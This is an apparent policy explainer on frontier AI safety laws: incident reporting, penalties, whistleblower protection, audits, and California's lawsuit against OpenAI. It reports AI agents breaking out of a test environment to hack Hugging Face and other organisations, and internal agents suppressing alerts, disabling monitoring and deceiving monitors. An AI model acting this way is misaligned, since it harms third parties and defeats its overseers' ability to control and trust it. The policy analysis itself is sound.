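- SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because the agents did things no user had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the breach. He has an obvious interest in defending his own bill, but its text supports him, provided the breach demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.
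- The first RAISE Act would probably have given the same result, since it used nearly the same list.
- The amended RAISE Act should give the same answer as SB 53, but it does not take effect until January 2027.
- Article 3(49) fits poorly, unless the agents exposed personal data or seriously damaged Hugging Face's property. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. OpenAI could still argue that the EU's duties didn't reach a prototype it never intended to put on the market.

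Under the criteria designed by Gomez and colleagues, the breach should escalate immediately as a loss of developer control.

### Did it matter, since OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway?

OpenAI had no legal duty to publish the breach, and disclosing it voluntarily let the company decide what outsiders could examine. It limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

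A company may also not disclose an incident at all. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, including break-ins by Claude models at three outside organizations. Mission Local found that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

An SB 53 report would have given the state an official record of the breach and a reason to ask questions, though it wouldn't have solved all of this, because it would have been short and confidential. The 15-day deadline also looks slow for these events, since the whole period the investigators studied was only three days longer.

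### What people proposed next

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

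This would be an improvement, because the word "could" means that nobody would have to be hurt first. But the request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers monitoring and doesn't explicitly include a duty to report the findings to the state. It also defines a serious incident by harm to an outside company, so a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else might not qualify.

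News reports somewhat exaggerated how much the request reversed OpenAI's position. Engadget writes that OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but the 2024 bill was SB 1047. Constantin writes that OpenAI once fought SB 53, but according to Diario TI, the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued for harmonized rules without naming SB 53.

In early September, state lawmakers Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had each written an AI safety law, asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. Third parties would check that the companies kept to it. According to KTVU, the lawmakers said that they were responding to how fast AI was moving and that the framework wouldn't replace legislation. It also wouldn't change what a developer has to report.

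The most detailed proposals came from California's government. Newsom ordered a review in September, with advice from four outside experts, and released its recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would expand incident reporting and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would set safety standards for developers, and independent organizations would test their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

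Expanding the list of reportable incidents would probably do more than shortening the deadline. If the state is right that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face breach, a 48-hour deadline for the same four types of incident wouldn't have required anyone to report it either.

The recommendations would also let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. It would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Like SB 1047's trigger, this one is based on risk, so officials wouldn't have to wait for an injury. But they could only act if they learned of the danger in time, which makes the reporting rules more important.

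*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. State Senator Josh Becker has announced a separate bill that would require large developers to devote a share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

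Anthropic has been promoting a federal bill that combines an early-warning requirement with a mass-casualty threshold. Under the draft described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The listed dangers include a developer losing control of a model. The government could block a release only if the model risked more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Requiring evaluators to report would make the system rely less on developers judging their own incidents, although developers might still be paying the evaluators.

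Attorney General Rob Bonta had already announced an investigation of the breach. He sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that Newsom released the recommendations. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Until California amends SB 53, developers must still report the law's four types of incident within 15 days.

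## Who checks compliance, and can the penalties deter a catastrophe?

Attorneys general handle most enforcement in the United States, and the European Commission handles it in the EU. The American fines are too small to matter much to a large AI company, and nobody could collect any fine after human extinction. Fines for missing safety plans or false statements partly avoid the problem of collection, because enforcers can impose them before anyone is hurt, provided someone has discovered the violation.

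### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, and legislators cut the figure to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a forbidden false statement. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law but no matching fine.

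SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. The fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order the company to change its conduct.

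New York's amended RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that a large developer can also owe $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct a false one.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers that withhold documents or refuse access to a model, and it can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

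The table applies these maximums to an imaginary company that has $20 billion in annual revenue and spent $500 million on computing power to train its model. The last column shows how long the company would take to earn each amount.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine for this company | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | California Attorney General | $50 million, then $150 million | 22 hours, then 2.7 days |
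| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | New York Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | 4.4 hours, then 13 hours |
| SB 53 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | New York Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | $600 million | 11 days |

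California would have to prove 600 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the state might argue that a company commits a new one each time it repeats a false statement.

### Nobody can collect a fine after extinction

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. This reason disappears for extinction, because there would be no court to order the payment and no company to make it. Raising the fine from $1 million to $1 trillion wouldn't change that. The prospect of their own deaths ought to make executives careful even without a law, but they may think the risk is tiny or tell themselves that a competitor would build the same model anyway.

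The threat of paying damages is also too weak to deter disasters that most people would survive. Suppose a company worth $300 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $3 billion. They would be financially better off rejecting a $5 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though it would prevent $100 billion in expected damage. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court might order.

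### Charging more for accidents that could have been worse

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't make a company pay after the worst disasters, so Weil would have them collect earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been far worse. Punitive damages are a sum that a defendant pays on top of the victim's actual losses. In a simple version of his proposal, a court would calculate them like this:

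punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident

For example, a model might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $100 million. It might also have a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident, in which its agents break into a hospital's network before someone stops them. If that happened, the company would owe the hospital its actual losses plus $1 billion. A company that expected to owe that much would probably spend more on containing its agents, and the same precautions might prevent the catastrophe.

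Weil's idea is appealing because it makes a company pay for a risk while there is still someone to pay. But a court would have to know how likely the catastrophe was. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $100 billion, or five years' revenue for the company in the table. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much, and the company would be judgment-proof again at the higher figure. The sums are even harder to use for extinction. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when weighing the costs of safety rules, which puts eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $80 billion.

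The proposal also faces a constitutional difficulty, because the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, though it has also let courts consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused. And because the proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, it would do nothing about a misaligned model that caused no trouble until it was powerful enough to overpower humanity.

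None of the four laws adopts Weil's formula. SB 1047 would have let the state ask for punitive damages, but only under California's ordinary rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. A company that was merely careless about a catastrophic risk wouldn't have owed them.

### Fines that come before the harm

A fine for a missing framework avoids both problems, because the courts still exist and the company can afford to pay. In this one respect, SB 53's fines are better designed than SB 1047's, most of which would have applied only after someone was hurt.

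The penalties are still very small. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a test it had promised to run and releasing its model a week early. If California caught it and imposed the maximum fine for one violation, the company would still be $49 million ahead. Under the EU's maximum fine, it would expect to lose money if the chance of being fined was higher than 1 in 12.

An official finding that the company lied about catastrophic risk might also damage its reputation, driving away customers such as banks and hospitals or discouraging researchers from working there. This could well matter more than a $1 million penalty, although the effect is hard to measure and would be weaker if the public had stopped paying attention.

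A larger fine wouldn't fully solve the problem, because these penalties punish broken promises and missing documents. A company that promised very little in its framework could comply with SB 53 and still release a model that later killed everyone.

### Which employees does SB 53 protect?

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has broken its framework. SB 53's special protection covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for deception clearly qualifies. An engineer who guards the model's weights probably does too, since the theft of weights can be a critical safety incident. A salesperson who sees an alarming email doesn't qualify. Neither do contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

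A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules.

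The first ground uses SB 53's harm threshold, so an employee who found that a model had been switching off its own monitoring would have to connect this with a disaster of that size. The second ground doesn't require any casualties. If the company had promised in its framework to stop using such a model but kept using it, the employee could report the broken promise. A specific framework therefore gives employees more to report, so a cautious company lawyer has another reason to keep it vague.

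California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of the law. An employee in sales, for example, could rely on it to report a false risk assessment. Employees outside the safety teams remain unprotected if they report something dangerous but legal. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had suggested protecting such reports. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which cover violations of the AI Act, also protect contractors and former employees.

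Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary, with names removed, of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed.

### Outside auditors

An auditor could check the evidence behind a company's statements without waiting for an employee to risk reporting a problem. If a company wrote that its model had never disabled monitoring in 10,000 hours of internal use, the auditor could ask for the logs. An official who receives only a summary can't check the claim this way.

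SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from 2026. Legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, but Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but it's much harder to judge whether those tests would detect a model that was hiding its abilities. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework never has to make that judgment. Another worry is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

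In 2026 California passed AB 1405, which concerns people who audit AI systems, and SB 813, which concerns independent organizations that verify AI safety. These laws may help create a profession of competent auditors, which hardly exists yet for frontier models. But neither seems to restore the duty dropped from SB 53, since Governor Newsom was still proposing independent testing of frontier models in his November recommendations.

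### New York's new office

New York's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance through a new AI office. According to DWT, the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The new office can also write rules, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no broad power to do so. Large developers will share the New York office's running costs.

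The office also has more control over how often companies report on models they use internally. In California, a large developer can summarize its internal risks every three months or choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to the change. DWT advises companies to consider asking for less frequent summaries, so the office may have to refuse such requests soon after the law takes effect in January 2027. The office's first annual report isn't due until January 2028.

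### Has any company broken SB 53?

As of December 2026, California doesn't seem to have announced any fines under SB 53. The best-known accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of violating the law several times.

The first accusation came in February, when the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

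OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it didn't believe the model had. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI may always have meant this, but a company has a lot of freedom if it can settle what its promise meant on the day it releases the model. A court might not accept the explanation.

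The second dispute is about which document counts. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which it should assess every new model for the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control, and give the model a level from one to three for each risk. In September, the Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a Fortune report.

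OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. This matters because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

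The September complaint looks stronger than the February one. OpenAI might have assigned the levels privately, but SB 53 requires a public summary of the assessments a company makes under its framework. If the May document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the missing levels will be hard to defend. Even so, one maximum fine for each of the three releases would total only $3 million.

### California sued OpenAI under older laws

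The state's biggest case so far doesn't seem to depend on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim for public nuisance. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a large number of people, as when a factory pollutes a river.

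The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they shouldn't be read as confirmed cyberattacks. In one of the other incidents, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

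Bonta also relies on OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The lawsuit is in effect about misalignment, and OpenAI's spokesman used the word "misaligned" in his reply.

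We can only guess why Bonta chose the older laws, but one likely reason is that neither has a casualty threshold. Under them, he can argue that OpenAI endangered the public without showing that anyone foresaw more than 50 deaths. He also avoids the question of whether OpenAI had to report the breach under SB 53, which the Office of Emergency Services had already answered in OpenAI's favor.

The fines are no bigger. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If every loss of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the fines for 80 incidents would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

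A court order could matter much more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Myrow, said a judge could make OpenAI monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He also pointed out that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement might prevent both the court order and the fuller account.

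The state seems to need those documents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, Johnson reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says he received mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

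No court has ruled on any of this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such warnings are decent evidence that OpenAI knew about the general danger, but weaker evidence that it knew its own test environment would fail.

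Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. In a joint letter to OpenAI in August, the states complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, which are also general laws.

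### Trusting companies and verifying what they say

The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53 describes the law's method as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. The evidence this produces should help legislators write better laws.

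So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. It seems to have learned about the 80 incidents from Bonta's investigation, after a breach had already become public.

Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and recommend building on it. They want California to strengthen the system of outside experts who evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The state can make some important choices without a new law, including how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to examine first.

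The report is useful but comes from people close to the policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led the California Report that first proposed "trust but verify", and he now works at Anthropic. One of its advisers has since moved to OpenAI. The report discloses both moves. They also illustrate a practical problem for any state that wants to verify these companies' claims, because the companies hire from the same small group of experts the state would need.

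### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could still end much of this enforcement. DWT thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets under President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill had still not passed by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A federal law that overrode only state rules written for AI developers might not affect Bonta's case, because he sued under laws that apply to every business.

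## Do mass-casualty thresholds neglect other harms, or stop short of preventing extinction?

Mass-casualty thresholds do some of both. SB 53's threshold leaves out most of the harm AI does today, even harm that adds up to thousands of deaths, and the law wouldn't stop a company from building a model that could kill everyone. Some critics think legislators chose the wrong dangers, while others think they chose the right one but did far too little about it.

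### The case that legislators chose the wrong dangers

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering and called for action on "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public should assess extreme risks, quotes the editorial.

Gebru and Torres go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that this ambition produces systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They criticize the pursuit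 of AGI rather than casualty thresholds, but someone who shares their view could see SB 53 as an easy way for companies to look responsible.

A related complaint is about whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", citing misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated but wouldn't rule out a catastrophe, partly because there are no early-warning indicators.

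Critics can fault these laws for neglecting present harms and still support them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that supports regulating AI, has been friendlier to such laws. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, praised a proposed California measure for trying to prevent harm before products reach the market, according to the AI Now Institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*. But she added that it did not address many current risks, such as biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare.

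AI experts disagree about this too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes selected survey answers about the biggest misconceptions in the debate. One respondent was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" than about evil AI. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible. These are individual remarks, so they don't show which view is more common.

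### Five thousand deaths that don't count

If 1,000 hospitals used a dosing assistant built on the same frontier model, the model could make the same rare mistake at all of them and kill five patients at each before the staff noticed. That would be 5,000 deaths, when 51 in a single incident would be enough to meet the threshold.

None of these deaths would count under SB 53. Each hospital's death toll is far below the threshold, and the law has no rule for adding up separate incidents, even when they share a cause. Even if the state argued that releasing the flawed model was a single incident, the deaths probably still wouldn't count, because a mistaken dose doesn't involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a listed crime, or a model escaping control. The EU's definition fits this case better, because the flaw spreads from one model to many businesses.

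SB 53's threshold concerns only what safety engineers call societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people at once. It leaves out individual risk, the probability that any one person will die in a given year. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take both terms from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power.

A limit on individual risk could cover the hospital deaths. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered similar to the everyday risks people normally accept. If all 5,000 patients died in California in one year, the risk to each of the state's roughly 39 million residents would be about 1.3 in 10,000, above his limit. If the same deaths were spread across the United States, the risk would be about 1 in 68,000, well below it.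 A limit on individual risk would therefore at least count these deaths, though it wouldn't always be stricter.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr observed that democracies use both measures, while autocracies and military organizations rely too heavily on societal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, and they blame technologists for replacing public debate about acceptable risk with an arms race and speculative "existential" risks. This criticism only partly applies to SB 53, because elected legislators, not technologists, chose the figure of 50 casualties. But the law lets each company decide how likely such a disaster may be before it has to hold back a model, and Khlaaf and Myers West think the public should make that kind of decision.

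It is also reasonable to treat one large disaster differently from many small ones. If a faulty medical tool causes deaths at a few hospitals, someone can find the mistake and withdraw the tool before it harms patients elsewhere. A single attack that kills 5,000 people leaves no time for such a correction, and it may overwhelm the hospitals that would otherwise treat the survivors. This difference justifies special precautions against large disasters, but someone still has to monitor small incidents to notice when they form a pattern.

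### Do other laws cover these harms?

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that no law has to cover everything. A law against arson isn't defective just because it omits burglary, and California has other laws for other AI harms.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions that one of these laws requires AI systems to identify themselves. The law bans using a bot to deceive Californians about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Unlike SB 53, it would probably cover much of the election campaign described earlier, in which AI agents posed as neighbors to keep people from voting.

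A newer law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue. The law has no casualty threshold, so a single user's death can be grounds for a lawsuit.

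The reply therefore holds fairly well for these two harms but less well for the hospitals. Families could sue for malpractice, and some medical software has to meet federal safety rules. But each hospital would see only its own five deaths, and the developer, which is best placed to find the common cause, would have no duty under SB 53 to look for it. The bot law is similarly limited because it applies to whoever uses the bot, not to the company that trained the model. Discrimination law can help a worker whose pay depends on a biased algorithm, but only if the worker finds out that an algorithm was involved.

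These gaps existed before SB 53, so the law would be to blame only if it had taken attention, money or political support away from closing them. Many critics believe that talk of extinction does this.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

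| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would not vary by topic.

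Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. Their concern about immediate harms also rose slightly in the first study, by 0.18 points, and the smaller rise in the third could easily have been chance. If people had a limited amount of worry to divide between the two kinds of harm, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

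One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third study didn't find the effect. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, though the evidence counts against a large or consistent distraction.

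People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

However, a legislature can be distracted even if the public isn't. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislative committee has limited hearing days and staff, so a month spent on engineered viruses leaves less time for biased pay. A small number of committee chairs, donors, lobbyists and experts also influence which topics are chosen, and their priorities may differ from the public's. And the participants read a few headlines once, while legislators may hear the same warnings for years.

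*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar point. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention are unresolved. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

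California's legislature passed SB 53 and the companion chatbot law in the same year, which is mildly reassuring. But we don't know what else it might have passed without SB 53. A proper test would compare hearings, staff time and enforcement budgets before and after extinction became a common topic in legislatures.

### The case that the laws do far too little about extinction

People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone don't think a law will prevent that by requiring developers to describe the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody could control a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods. They want governments to stop anyone from building one.

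The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, has also called for limits on AI development. In June 2026 it warned that "[w]e are approaching a runaway to superintelligence". In the headline of its *Statement* of 28 September, it called for pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement", which means using AI to build better AI.

SB 53 contains no such limit, so a company that kept its promises and told the truth could lawfully keep training a model its own researchers feared.

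The laws' own sponsors seem to agree that disclosure is not enough. In September 2026, they asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, though none of the sponsors' laws requires it.

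But the framework would be voluntary, which is unlikely to satisfy people who want a halt. When the White House issued an executive order on AI in June, the president of the Future of Life Institute called it an important step but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

Critics who don't call for a halt also find SB 53 weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks verification, and quotes Governor Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also concludes that the law isn't enough, and makes a comparison with nuclear power, where regulators added inspections and continuous monitoring to physical containment.

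SB 53 may not change much at the most careful companies. Anthropic said the law would formalize what it and other AI companies were already doing, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. Making voluntary practices compulsory has some value, especially at companies that would otherwise skip them. But a law that preserves Anthropic's current practices will do little to reassure anyone who thinks those practices could lead to extinction.

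An inadequate law can still be worth having, even for someone who expects the worst. If the race to build stronger AI carried a 2 percent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), the risk over ten years would be about 18 percent. If disclosure halved the yearly risk, the ten-year risk would drop to about 10 percent, saving hundreds of millions of lives in expectation. Someone who believed a halt would bring the risk close to zero could reasonably support the law and still consider it a failure. Halving the risk is a very generous assumption for a law that works mainly through disclosure.

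### Is disclosure a step toward stricter rules?

Supporters of SB 53 often defend it as a beginning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law starts with structured transparency, which avoids freezing the technology while building the evidence that later regulation will need. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement, calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, but says governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they handle catastrophic risk.

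Better evidence does arrive, sometimes quickly. The final California Report on Frontier AI Policy, quoted in a California State Senate press release, found that evidence of loss-of-control and weapons risks had grown in the three months since the March 2025 draft.

Stricter rules would also need some of what these laws provide. To limit the largest training runs, a government must define which ones count, know who is carrying them out, and employ people who understand them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act supply a definition, and New York adds a register of companies and a specialized office.

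Events in 2026 support only part of this reply. Within four months, the Hugging Face breach led Newsom to propose stricter rules. But the evidence didn't come from SB 53's reporting system, because state officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the breach.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model before it exists, because developers don't have to notify the state when they start a large training run. Newsom's recommendation that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development would help more, because it concerns models that are still being developed.

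A weak first law could make a stronger one less likely. Legislators who have passed a bill on catastrophic risk may feel that they have dealt with the subject and move on. Congress could also set California's requirements as a national maximum, which is why critics argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard.

A government that already has staff and definitions could respond much faster to a frightening but survivable accident, so the value of this preparation depends mostly on whether such an accident happens before one that causes extinction.

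### Can people support one rule for different reasons?

Two neighbors can sign the same petition for a speed bump, one because she has small children and the other because fast cars keep him awake. They don't have to agree on whether safety matters more than sleep.

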